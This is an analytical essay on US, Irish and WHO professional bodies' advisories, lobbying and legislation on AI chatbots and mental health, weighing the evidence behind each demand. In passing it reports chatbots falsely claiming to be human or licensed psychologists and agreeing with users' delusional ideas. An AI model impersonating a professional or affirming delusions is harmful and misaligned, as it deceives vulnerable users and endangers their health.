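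The rest of Prinstein's testimony shows the risk of an association presenting science and advocacy together. It ends with a table that lists each harm, the psychological principle behind it and a policy to address it. For teenagers who lose practice with real people, the policy is to fund digital literacy lessons that include strategies for healthy relationships. The table has no column for evidence that the policies work, so a senator could easily assume that the research behind the first two columns also supports the third.

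The strength of that research is also hard to judge from the testimony. Prinstein acknowledged in a footnote that several of his sources were preprints or preliminary data. He told the senators that research on adolescents "consistently" links using AI for companionship with greater loneliness and worse mental health. His only citation for this is an unpublished manuscript about young adults, though he counts people up to about 25 as adolescents.

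Publishing the proposed law separately from the health advice lets readers accept the evidence even if they reject the law. If both appear in one document, a company that opposes the law has a reason to attack the evidence, and a parent who dislikes regulation has a reason to ignore the health advice. Separate publication also makes it easier for lawmakers to see which proposals would benefit the association's members.

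An association could have its panel publish the evidence first, and its board publish proposals under the board's own name a few weeks later. For each proposal, the board would give the evidence that the law would work, the people it would burden, the value judgement involved and any financial stake the board's members have. Two documents will attract less attention than one, and journalists may report them as one anyway. The separation will look superficial if the same official presents both. But it takes little extra work, and it makes the board look for evidence about laws, which is easy to overlook when there is so much to read about chatbots.

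### How the psychologists' requests grew

The American Psychological Association began with a narrow request. In a December 2024 letter, it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether chatbot companies were deceiving people. Two lawsuits against Character.AI had prompted the letter, according to Harrison Dupré in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, complained of chatbots that misrepresent themselves as human and as "qualified, licensed professionals, such as psychologists". To support that complaint, the association had to show only that chatbots made such claims and that the claims were false.

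By February 2025 Evans was making a broader argument, warning an FTC panel that chatbots programmed to reinforce a user's thinking could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). He cited court cases about two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. Those cases were good evidence that the chatbots had posed as psychologists, but much weaker evidence that they had caused the harm.

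That September the association took its proposals to Congress. On 3 September, Wright (2025) asked a House committee for mandatory independent testing of AI models before release, privacy law, research funding and lessons in AI literacy. Two weeks later Prinstein repeated these requests to the Senate and added others, including a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals, constant disclosure that a chatbot is not human, protective default settings for minors and a right to "mental privacy" that would cover data from brain sensors. He did not ask for a ban on AI companions for minors.

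The association's lobbying in 2026 also covered its members' livelihoods. In February more than 180 psychology professionals went to Washington for a day of meetings on the psychology workforce and psychology research, and the American Psychological Association's *Act Now* (2026) invited other members to write to Congress about the same topics. One of the bills it promoted would expand behavioural health coverage under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Better coverage might help patients far more than any rule about chatbots, but it would also pay psychologists. An association that lobbies for it should therefore disclose this when it asks for laws on chatbots.

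### What the doctors asked for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses on 22 April 2026, according to Medical Economics. Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health*, written for the AMA's website, lists the requests. The AMA wants chatbots to disclose that they are machines, never claim to be licensed clinicians, and reliably identify suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. It also wants Congress to ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations.

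The AMA's most consequential request was a ban on chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness. Healthcare Dive reports that the AMA wants the Food and Drug Administration to review any such chatbot as a medical device. This is better than a simple ban because a company with good trial results could get its product approved. The AMA also acknowledged that well-designed tools could help people who cannot find or afford care.

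The AMA supported its requests partly by citing congressional hearings. According to MedCity News, the AMA wrote in its letters that hearings in 2025 had "emphasized several critical mental health concerns", including emotional dependency and distortion of reality. But witnesses raise the concerns at hearings, and the psychologists' association had supplied some of those witnesses, so the AMA was partly repeating to Congress what another association had already told it.

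### What lawmakers did

New York passed the first law written specifically for chatbots as part of its 2025 budget. It requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved on 13 October. The two laws have similar rules on transparency and safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). California's adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including a ban on sexually explicit material and a reminder every three hours to take a break.

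Laws on AI therapy developed separately. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises several. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy and lets them use AI only for support tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping. Nevada bars companies from presenting a chatbot as a therapist or programming it to do a therapist's work. California's AB 489 bars AI systems from using terms that imply a health care licence.

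In 2026, legislators in 34 states proposed around 100 chatbot bills, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. New York's legislature went further than most. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes a bill that would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The headline was premature because the legislature had passed the bill but the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it.

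Congress has moved more slowly than the states, which PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes as filling the gap. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. The House preferred the milder KIDS Act, which provides for disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes that the Senate had its own versions of some of these measures. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation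 Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

The table gives the latest recorded step for each measure as of December 2026.

| Measure | Main effect | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Efforts to detect suicidal thoughts; disclosure | In force |
| California SB 243 | Crisis protocol; disclosure and limits for minors | In force |
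| California LEAD Act | Limits on minors' access to companions | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| Illinois AI therapy law | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy | Signed, August 2025 |
| Nevada AB 406 | No chatbots presented as therapists | In force since July 2025 |
| California AB 489 | No AI systems implying a health care licence | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 903 | Limits on AI in psychotherapy | Vetoed, 30 September 2026 |
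| New York S 9051 | No companion chatbots for minors | Passed by the legislature, June 2026 |
| Federal GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors | Sent to the full Senate, May 2026 |
| Federal KIDS Act | Disclosure, crisis resources and breaks for minors | Passed by the House, June 2026 |
| FTC inquiry | Seven companies must explain how they test and monitor chatbots | Orders issued, September 2025; no outcome in JCOTS's August 2026 list |

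### Cited, or decisive?

Counting citations can mislead an association that wants to know whether its advisory changed a law. In February 2026, two senators cited an article from the American Psychological Association's magazine in a letter to the FTC about chatbots (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026, *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*). They used the article as a source on how many of the oldest Americans have disabilities. Someone counting citations through a computer search for the association's name would include the letter as evidence of influence on chatbot policy.

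Bill analyses, which legislative staff write to brief members before a vote, are more informative because they show what information lawmakers were given. One California Legislature analysis of SB 243 cites *Scientific American* on companions and mental health and a statistics website on the number of Character.AI users. Staff short of time may find a magazine article more useful than an advisory. JCOTS cites the psychologists' association for a survey of its members, but the people JCOTS thanks for information come from research groups, campaign groups and two industry bodies, and none come from a health profession's association.

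A second test is to compare what an association requested with what a law contains. Unusual provisions are better evidence than common ones, which several groups may have requested. For example, the psychologists, the AMA and a coalition that filed a complaint with regulators in June 2025 (Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025)) all wanted chatbots to stop posing as licensed professionals. Prinstein's most distinctive request, the right to mental privacy, does not appear in JCOTS's list of what most state chatbot bills contain, and he did not request the GUARD Act's most distinctive provision, the ban on companions for minors.

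Shared wording can show where a bill came from. California's SB 903 began with the same title as the Illinois law, the "Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act", and similar definitions of the tasks a therapist may use AI for. Its drafters must have worked from the Illinois text or a common source. Any association that wants credit for SB 903's contents would have to show what it added to the text they started from.

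Timing can rule out influence on a bill but can't prove it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) analyzed the bill for a hearing on 8 April 2025. The psychologists published their advisory on AI and adolescents in June and the one on generative AI chatbots in November, a month after Newsom had signed the bill. Neither advisory can have prompted the bill, though the June one could have affected later amendments. The association's letter to the FTC came before the hearing, but so did the lawsuit that had helped prompt the letter, and the lawsuit could have influenced the bill on its own.

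The FTC's inquiry is harder to explain. The agency sent its orders on 11 September 2025, nine months after the psychologists' letter and five days before Prinstein testified, so the letter could have prompted them but his testimony could not. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025) lists questions about how companies make money from users' engagement, approve characters and reduce harm to children, which go well beyond false claims to be a psychologist. The FTC had also received the consumer coalition's complaint by then, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies in August. The letter may have helped put chatbots on the agency's agenda, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of the complaint or the attorneys general.

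### Parents, lawsuits and a presidential order

Lawsuits and campaigning by bereaved parents explain the companion laws better than the advisories do. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died after using Character.AI, held a press conference with Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to his office. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves were in the room when the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). Josh Hawley, the bill's lead sponsor, spoke about Setzer's death, K-12 Dive reported. His co-author Richard Blumenthal thanked the parents for their "leadership and bravery", according to Blumenthal's office.

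Politicians have a reason to credit grieving parents publicly even if something else persuaded them. But the timing and contents of the bills are also consistent with the parents' influence. The lawsuits came before the psychologists' first letter, and a ban on companions for minors is closer to what a parent in Garcia's position might want than to what the association requested.

Federal policy and industry lobbying also shaped state laws. In December 2025 a presidential order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors as a result. Industry lobbying changed SB 243. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes regular audits by independent third parties, which JCOTS does not mention among the final requirements. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch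 supported that earlier version. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after companies won changes such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

SB 903 is the clearest test of what professional bodies can do themselves. The California Psychological Association, the state's association of marriage and family therapists, and a behavioural health association sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually the outside group that proposed it. Senator Padilla wrote this bill too, and his office promoted it with an American Psychiatric Association survey in which 80% of members were concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. That finding is better evidence for training professionals than for restricting chatbots.

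LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, and that the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The professional bodies had got a bill written and almost unanimously approved, but not enacted. SB 243 became law even though it attracted more opposition and had no outside sponsor (the final California Legislature analysis gives its source as "Author"). Two bills are too few to establish a general rule.

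To show that its advisory changed a bill and was not just cited, an association would need records of the change. It could log each meeting with lawmakers, the clause it proposed, and the text of the bill before and after. An outside researcher could then interview staff and request correspondence under public-records laws. Comparing states where the association lobbied with similar states where it did not would also help, because a clause that appears equally often in both probably came from somewhere else.

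### The evidence behind each provision

JCOTS describes the available policy solutions as untested, but some of them need much less testing than others.

| Provision | Evidence it needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | Chatbots mislead people, and users notice the disclosure | Chatbots recorded claiming to be human |
| Ban on posing as a licensed professional | Chatbots make such claims | Court filings and journalists' conversations |
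| Crisis protocol | Software detects most crises, and more people reach help | Tests with simulated patients; unchecked company counts |
| Break reminders | Users stop, and are better off for it | No basis given for the intervals in the laws |
| Age limit for companions | Harm to minors, age checks that work, and an acceptable cost to adults | Very little on minors |
| Ban on AI therapy | Patients do worse with it than with the help they would otherwise get | Trials of therapy chatbots that suggest a benefit, with low certainty |

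The first two provisions are mainly about honesty, so they need no proof that chatbots damage anyone's health. Enforcing them is harder. Character.AI already had a notice at the foot of each chat that the bot was not a real person, but Harrison Dupré found a popular "therapist" on the site that claimed to be human and to have a Harvard degree. A law that requires only a notice would not have stopped this, so the law should also cover what the chatbot writes. An association that claims disclosure will make people less dependent on companions needs a trial to support it, because Replika's users know they are talking to software and many become attached to it anyway.

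Existing law may already cover some false claims by chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI's owner over a character called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". A federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, would cover such claims in law and finance as well as medicine (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers*, 2026).

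The ethical case for crisis protocols is strong, because few people would defend a chatbot that ignores a suicidal message. The number of users who contact a helpline and get through is a more useful measure of these protocols than the number of referrals, though companies and states will be tempted to use referrals. Referrals rise when more users are in crisis, but also when the software flags messages more readily. A company could estimate how many users got through by following up with those who agree to it.

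Neither the three-hour break reminder nor the old two-hour limit on screen time came from a study of when use becomes harmful. In the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would probably have reached almost none of the participants. JCOTS suggests a two-hour reminder for adults as well as minors. A reminder inconveniences users so little that weak evidence is enough to try one, but an association should not present it as protection.

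Age limits need the most evidence, because they affect children who benefit from companions and adults who have to prove their age. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans were ineffective for social media and would be ineffective for chatbots. She prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. She is right to object to the burdens of bans, but Prinstein's figure for children under 13 counts against parental controls too. A rule against romantic role-play with users known to be minors would depend on neither age verification nor parental controls.

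Of the laws a professional body might ask for, a ban on AI therapy has the weakest support and presents the greatest conflict of interest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) attributes the spread of chatbots for mental health partly to an overburdened care system. For patients who cannot find a therapist, the fair comparison is between a chatbot and no treatment. The Illinois law would prevent a company from offering a chatbot such as Therabot as standalone therapy, however well it did in trials.

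Such bans are also awkward to enforce. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses several kinds of therapist, reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year. The three it described all concerned therapists' own use of AI, such as pasting a client's identifying details into a chatbot. People harmed by a chatbot may not think of complaining to a licensing board, and the board could not tell which of four state boards would handle such a complaint under SB 903. It expected about 150 more complaints a year about its own licensees and asked for a half-time analyst. In August, after amendments, the board still wanted changes before it would fully support the bill.

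An association can ask lawmakers to use the law itself to collect the missing evidence. JCOTS recommends a review of incident reports and risk assessments one year after a law takes effect. NBCC, which certifies counsellors, notes in its *Federal Policy Framework on AI* that the KIDS Act would direct two federal research agencies to study the long-term effects of chatbots on minors' mental health. It would be quicker to require large companies to randomly assign users to get break reminders after 30 minutes, one hour or three hours, and to publish how long each group kept chatting and how they felt a month later. The legislature could then set the interval based on the results.

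## How the advisories issued so far measure up

Since the middle of 2025, professional bodies have given advice on chatbots in documents ranging from a 16-page advisory to a press release. The American Psychological Association published first, in June 2025, with an advisory on teenagers and AI in general. Six later documents deal more directly with chatbots as companions or therapists:

- the American Psychological Association's November 2025 advisory on chatbots and wellness apps
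- the Royal College of Psychiatrists' February 2026 press release about children waiting for care in England
- *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026), a joint position that the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy and the Psychological Society of Ireland issued in March
- WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), an account of January's online workshop on AI and mental health
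- the American Academy of Pediatrics' June 2026 answer to a clinician's question
- *AI Chatbots: What Parents Should Know* (2026), a July fact sheet from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry

Although fact sheets are not expected to contain systematic reviews, the table applies the same tests to all six advisories because a parent who finds a fact sheet online cannot know what standard it was written to meet. "Fit" means whether the evidence is strong enough for what the body asks people to do.

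| Document | Scope | Evidence cited | Benefits and contrary evidence | Certainty stated | Authors named | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' advisory | Chatbots and wellness apps used for mental health | 62 works, few on companions | Some benefits; main companion trials missing | For types of product, not for each claim | 15 panel members, 7 staff | Good on honesty, weak on design |
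| Royal College press release | Children waiting for care in England | Waiting-list figures | None | Cautious on reliance, flat on safeguards | Two officials quoted | Good |
| Irish joint position | "AI therapy", without a definition | Three works on human therapy | Some uses of AI accepted; therapy chatbot trials missing | None | None | Weak for a ban, better for licensing |
| January workshop | All generative AI | None in WHO's account | Benefits in passing | None | Organisers and a few speakers | Good on monitoring, weak on wider action |
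| Paediatricians' answer | Chatbots and young adolescents | 17 references | Benefits listed; trial results missing | "Still learning" | None | Good, but borrowed on companions |
| Child psychiatrists' fact sheet | Companions, broadly described | None | Appeal described; benefits missing | Mostly "may" and "can" | None | Reasonable for young children, weak for teenagers |

The table has no columns for declarations of interest or review dates because none of the six documents includes either. The paediatricians come closest to giving a review date, since their page shows when they last updated it. The psychologists' advisory was a year old in November 2026 and gives no date for its next version.

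### What the psychologists admitted and what they demanded

The June 2025 advisory, *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*, covers everything from autocomplete to chatbots. Kaminske, in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, compares it to the association's social media advisory because the panel again declined to call the technology all good or all bad. On companions, the panel wrote that adolescents "may struggle" to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding, and concluded that they are "likely" to place more trust in AI characters, especially those that pose as friends (quoted in Gallagher, *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, 2025).

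The panel states its conclusion more confidently than its premise supports. It also assumed that trust in a chatbot comes from confusion about what it is, but a teenager may know that a chatbot feels nothing and still take its advice. If so, reminding her that it is a machine will not protect her much.

In November the association narrowed its subject to products that people use for their mental health. But it grouped Character.AI with ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, which makes its advice on companions hard to follow. It defines general-purpose chatbots as systems designed and marketed for finding information, getting tasks done and generating ideas, and Character.AI hardly fits that definition. In a table, however, the association describes the same category as chatbots that people use for "companionship" or as a "friend". The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional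 Support*, a supportive response, follows the association's grouping and tells readers that companion AI counts as general-purpose.

There is a case for grouping companion apps with general-purpose chatbots, since people confide in both and neither was built as a treatment. But grouping them means a parent cannot tell whether the association is more worried about an app that plays a boyfriend or one that helps with essays.

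The panel acknowledged that research on general-purpose chatbots and mental health used "methods that do not allow for strong conclusions", citing a single interview-based study of ChatGPT. Yet it told developers, policymakers and clinicians in dozens of places what they "must" do. That isn't necessarily a fault, because some actions need less evidence than others, but the panel never explained which of its demands could rest on weak evidence.

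Evidence that chatbots pose as licensed professionals is enough to justify a law against it. The advice not to replace a therapist with a chatbot is also reasonable for anyone who has a therapist. It is less helpful to young people for whom, as the panel acknowledged, a chatbot may be the only private outlet. Users who notice signs of over-reliance are told to seek help from a qualified professional, but many of them have been unable to find one.

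The panel's demands about design have less support. It wanted developers to limit a chatbot's memory to prevent the illusion of a continuous relationship, but it cited a review of ethical questions, not a trial. Limiting memory might weaken attachment, but a chatbot might also answer a question about painkillers without any record that the user had mentioned suicide the day before. A company could test for both effects before anyone made the change compulsory.

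The advisory's 78 references cover 62 different works. It left out the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, and the experiments in which De Freitas and colleagues found that companions briefly relieve loneliness. It cited the survey of students who used Replika as evidence that chatbots foster dependence, but did not mention that a few of them credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts, even though the paper's title includes "suicide mitigation".

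Some references support only half of a claim. The panel suggested that dependence might be more common in low-income and rural communities, where a chatbot may become someone's main source of support. It cited two sources, a government page of statistics on children's mental health and a government blog post about rural health care. These sources can show that care is scarce, but not that anyone has come to depend on a chatbot as a result.

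The panel made a similar mistake in the technology's favour when it cited a 2016 trial of a web-based relationship programme as evidence that AI tools for mental health improve relationships. Brian Doss, who led that trial, sat on the panel. Panel members wrote at least two of the 62 works, a great improvement on the 2005 video game resolution, whose authors had helped write most of the research they cited.

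The association named all 15 panel members and their employers. Four members listed a company: two technology firms, mpathic and Wayde AI, and two care providers, Mosaic Pediatric Therapy and Newport Healthcare. Naming employers is useful, but it does not show who owns shares, receives consulting fees or would gain from a particular recommendation. For example, the panel asked for independent audits of mental health chatbots before release and continuing human audits afterwards, so readers should be able to see whether any member's employer sells such services. The panel itself urged researchers to keep independent research free from conflicts of interest.

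The association's stake is clearest in the final recommendation, which asks policymakers to keep funding programmes that train, recruit and retain mental health professionals. One of the three staff members who led the project was the association's deputy chief of advocacy for science and technology. Someone who knows the law is useful here, but having an advocacy official help lead the project makes it harder to separate the health advice from the lobbying.

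The advice to clinicians is the best part of the advisory. The panel asked them to bring up chatbot use with patients themselves and to look for particular problems, such as reassurance-seeking in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder or a chatbot's agreement with delusional ideas. The list of groups at special risk is less helpful to the public because it covers so much of the population that the warning is hardly targeted: adolescents, people with anxiety, isolated people, people in low-income communities and those in rural areas with little access to care.

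The panel did allow chatbots as a supportive addition to an existing relationship with a therapist, but this detail is easily left out. The University of Minnesota's headline, *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*, omits it, even though panel member Richard Landers works at the university.

### A softer guide, and a new interest

In June 2026 the American Psychological Association published a guide that an ordinary user could follow. The association advises users to verify health information with a practitioner, ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking, and limit their use to keep it from interfering with sleep, work or social life. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* lists acceptable uses from the guide, such as organising thoughts and preparing for an appointment.

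These suggestions suit the evidence better than a general warning because most are easy to try and to drop. They will work worst for the people in most danger, since someone who is becoming delusional is unlikely to ask a chatbot to argue with him. A chatbot asked for research-backed advice can also still invent the research.

The survey that accompanied the guide is also evidence against a single rule for everyone. About 54% of the psychologists were comfortable with some of their patients using chatbots, while 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. A psychologist could give both answers, because one patient may be a student who rehearses job interviews with a chatbot and another a man who believes it is sending him messages from God.

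Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that the association has also launched a "digital badge" programme, which rates the scientific backing and privacy protections of digital mental health tools, including AI products. Such ratings could help consumers, since few of these products have been tested. But the association now awards badges in the same market it warns people about. It should mention the programme, and any fees it collects, in every future advisory on the subject.

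### Why two academies seem to disagree

The paediatricians regard "avoid all chatbots" as unrealistic advice. A month later, the child psychiatrists wrote that AI companions "are not safe for children" and that parents should strongly consider restricting or removing access. The two groups were mostly writing about different products, but a parent who read both might conclude that they disagree about the danger.

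The paediatricians separate general-purpose chatbots from companions, and reject only the idea of avoiding chatbots altogether. On companions, they relay Common Sense Media's recommendation that nobody under 18 should use them. The child psychiatrists describe companions in terms that fit ChatGPT almost as well as Replika. They define a companion as a program that responds in ways that may feel like talking to "a helpful friend", and list help with schoolwork among the reasons teenagers use one.

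Four cases show where the advice really differs.

| Case | Paediatricians | Child psychiatrists |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-year-old uses Character.AI | Relay advice against it | Unsafe; consider removing access |
| A 16-year-old uses Character.AI | Relay advice against it | Discourage it until she is mature enough |
| A 16-year-old uses ChatGPT for homework | Could be useful, with guidance | Unclear, because the definition is so broad |
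| A 16-year-old confides in ChatGPT every night | Ask about it and watch for warning signs | Probably counts as a companion, so discourage it until she is mature enough |

Both bodies steer the 10-year-old away from Character.AI. The paediatricians' page is stricter about the 16-year-old using the same app, although the headline messages suggest the opposite. The two bodies appear to disagree about the homework case only because the child psychiatrists use a broad definition. How the advice applies to the nightly confidences depends on whether a companion is a kind of product or a way of using one.

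A shared definition would remove most of the contradiction. The two pages would still differ on older teenagers, for whom one uses a fixed age and the other a test of maturity. A fixed age is easy to apply but treats a steady 17-year-old like a troubled 13-year-old. Maturity is a better criterion in principle, but the child psychiatrists do not explain how a parent would recognise it, and no study has compared the two approaches.

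The child psychiatrists' fact sheet has no references, so readers cannot check its claims. It also contains two versions of the same paragraph. In one, "engagement with" AI companions can prevent children from learning social skills at the right age, and in the other, "frequently using" them can. This looks like an editing slip, but the difference matters to a parent whose child has tried a companion twice. No study has measured either effect. The fact sheet discusses suicide as a risk, but the only emergency number it gives is 911, at the very end, and it does not mention the 988 crisis line.

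The same body had taken a more welcoming view of AI in medicine a month earlier. Its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) describes "significant opportunities" to improve care for children and calls for testing, disclosure to families and protection of patients' data. The statement also discloses that AI helped write it. The two positions are consistent, because a tool under a doctor's supervision is different from an app on a child's phone. Together they favour the AI that the body's members would control, which is another reason to publish the evidence for each position.

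The paediatricians' answer gives 17 references and lists benefits, including a place to rehearse relationships and help for adolescents with autism or limited English. Three of the references pool studies of chatbots and mental health, but the answer gives none of their results. It does report a study in which experts rated therapy chatbots poorly on methods and safety, so a clinician who does not follow the links will see that criticism without the pooled results.

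The paediatricians also changed the examples in a finding they took from the psychologists. The psychologists wrote that general-purpose chatbots, such as Character.AI and ChatGPT, had little evidence or expert input behind them. The paediatricians attribute a similar statement to them, but give ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. They left out Character.AI because they count it as a companion. The statement may be true of all four products, but readers will assume that the psychologists were writing about the three the paediatricians name.

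None of the six documents separately warns parents about romantic or sexual role-play, the use with the strongest case for precaution. The child psychiatrists come closest, describing flirtatious and sexual topics as confusing and inappropriate, especially for young children, but their practical advice is about companions in general.

### The Irish case for a ban

The three Irish bodies made the most drastic demand, a law banning AI therapy. Their best argument is that people in distress cannot easily judge whether they are getting good therapy, because they are not trained to know "what good process is". Most countries handle the same problem in medicine by deciding in advance who may practise. The bodies' argument does not require proof that chatbots do worse than therapists.

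A therapist who ignores a client's plan to kill himself may lose the right to work, but a chatbot faces no such sanction and has no legal duty to alert anyone. A warning would be a poor substitute for a law, since the people at greatest risk are often the least able to act on a warning. A chatbot can also reach a whole country within weeks, so AI therapy could become normal before anyone has set safeguards or gathered evidence. On this view, a company should have to show that its product works before offering it as therapy, as drug companies must.

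That is a good argument for licensing, but the bodies supported their demand with research on a different question. All three of their references concern the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient, and none is about AI. One of them, a 2018 meta-analysis led by Christoph Flückiger, found a correlation of about 0.28 between the quality of that relationship and how well patients did, which means the two shared about 8% of their variation. This finding is useful for understanding human therapists, but it cannot show that software fails without such a relationship.

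The bodies also wrote that there is "no evidence" that AI can achieve what the human relationship does. Four months earlier, the American Psychological Association (APA) had cited a review of whether patients can form a therapeutic alliance with a digital tool. The APA accepted that some studies point to the possibility, but called for more research and noted ethical concerns. Both documents cite the same 2020 review of how the alliance works in human therapy, the APA's to support caution and the Irish one to support a ban. The Irish position does not mention the trials in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression. The bodies could fairly have called those trials weak, but lawmakers needed to know about them.

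The spokespeople made stronger claims than the position did. In the bodies' press release, *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026), Ger McNamara of the Psychological Society of Ireland said AI therapy had been shown to do "great harm to individuals" and called for a ban "for the safety of humanity". Case reports and lawsuits justify concern, but they don't support claims this broad.

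The bodies also leave it unclear how much they want to ban. The position accepts "approved/regulated psychotherapeutic tools", but states a few paragraphs later that therapists "cannot be replaced or augmented" by AI. In the press release, Lorcan Martin, the College's president, asked for a ban on "unregulated" AI therapy and for clinical standards for any AI tool used in a psychological context. *Reflections on the latest developments in psychiatry* (Mulholland, 2026) reports that Martin told the College's conference that week, "we do not oppose appropriately developed and regulated technology". He objected to bots and companions acting as "ersatz therapists".

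Martin's version is much easier to defend than the title of the joint position, and a lawmaker who read only the title would draft a different bill. Martin's version would let a company with good trial results seek approval, and it would put the burden of proof on companies that sell therapy without such results.

Any bill would also need to define AI therapy. *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes an insurer's survey in Ireland, in which about 61% of people had asked AI for mental health advice and 45% had seen a professional. A ban on all such advice would affect a majority of the people surveyed. If the ban covered only products sold as therapy, most of them could carry on as before, including those who confide in the general-purpose chatbots and companions that worry professional bodies most.

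The three bodies reported that they represent 14,300 professionals. This figure is the sum of their memberships, so it counts twice anyone who belongs to two of them, and it does not show how many members favour a ban. Neither the position nor the press release mentions that the bodies' members would face less competition if the ban succeeded.

The contrast between regulated humans and unregulated machines is also less clear than the position implies. The Irish Times' *Should therapists be in therapy?* (2026) reports that psychotherapists are still in dispute with Coru, the state regulator, over training. Accredited therapists say Coru's proposed rules would dilute standards they already uphold voluntarily, which Coru denies. Many therapists may well be highly trained, but part of the profession has so far relied on voluntary standards.

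Only weeks earlier, the Psychological Society of Ireland had been more cautious about a social media ban for teenagers. The Irish Examiner's *Psychologists warn of risks from overly restrictive social media ban for teens* covers its submission to a parliamentary committee. There can be good reasons to treat the two technologies differently, since nobody presents Instagram as a psychologist. But unlike social media, AI companions can compete with psychologists for clients, so the society had a particular reason to explain the difference.

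The demand reached politicians. Lobbying.ie, Ireland's official lobbying register, records that the society met a member of parliament, Sorca Clarke, and discussed how she would begin work on a bill. The counselling association's entry lists a meeting with Clarke and a letter to the minister for mental health. In April another member, Liam Quaide, asked about plans to ban AI therapy "or programmes mimicking therapy" (HSE, *Question from Deputy Liam Quaide*, 2026). The bodies had used the same phrase in their press release, so he or his staff had probably read it. *Fianna Fáil TD launches bill* (Finnerty, 2026) describes a September bill to stop under-16s from talking to "AI friends". That bill is about companions and age, so it is not the law the three bodies requested.

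### How a workshop's advice became WHO's

Participants in the January workshop, which a university centre organised with WHO's support, made three recommendations. They wanted governments, health systems and industry to treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. They also wanted assessments of AI products to include mental health, and tools for mental health support to be designed with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness. WHO attributes all three recommendations to the workshop.

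Three days after WHO published that account, the attribution had changed. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) opens by saying that WHO "has published three recommendations". The same sentence mentions the workshop, so a careful reader could work out that the recommendations came from its participants, but not from the headline alone. DevelopmentAid's *WHO experts warn* presents the participants as WHO's own experts. EMJ's *Experts Flag AI as Public Mental Health Concern* (2026) has a more accurate headline but lists WHO as the author of its source. Anyone who copies that reference will cite WHO for the opinion of about 30 invited specialists.

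WHO made it easy to mistake the account for WHO guidance by publishing it under its own name, quoting three of its officials, and describing its collaborating centres as producing "evidence-based recommendations" that support its work on standards. A sentence at the top would have helped, such as "These are the participants' views and not WHO guidance."

The distinction matters because WHO's guidance normally follows a review of the evidence, while these recommendations came from a one-day online workshop. The recommendation to monitor effects on mental health needs little evidence, since monitoring is a way to gather it. Calling the use of generative AI a public mental health concern is vaguer. It could mean that the subject deserves study or that chatbots are making the population ill, and newspapers could report it either way.

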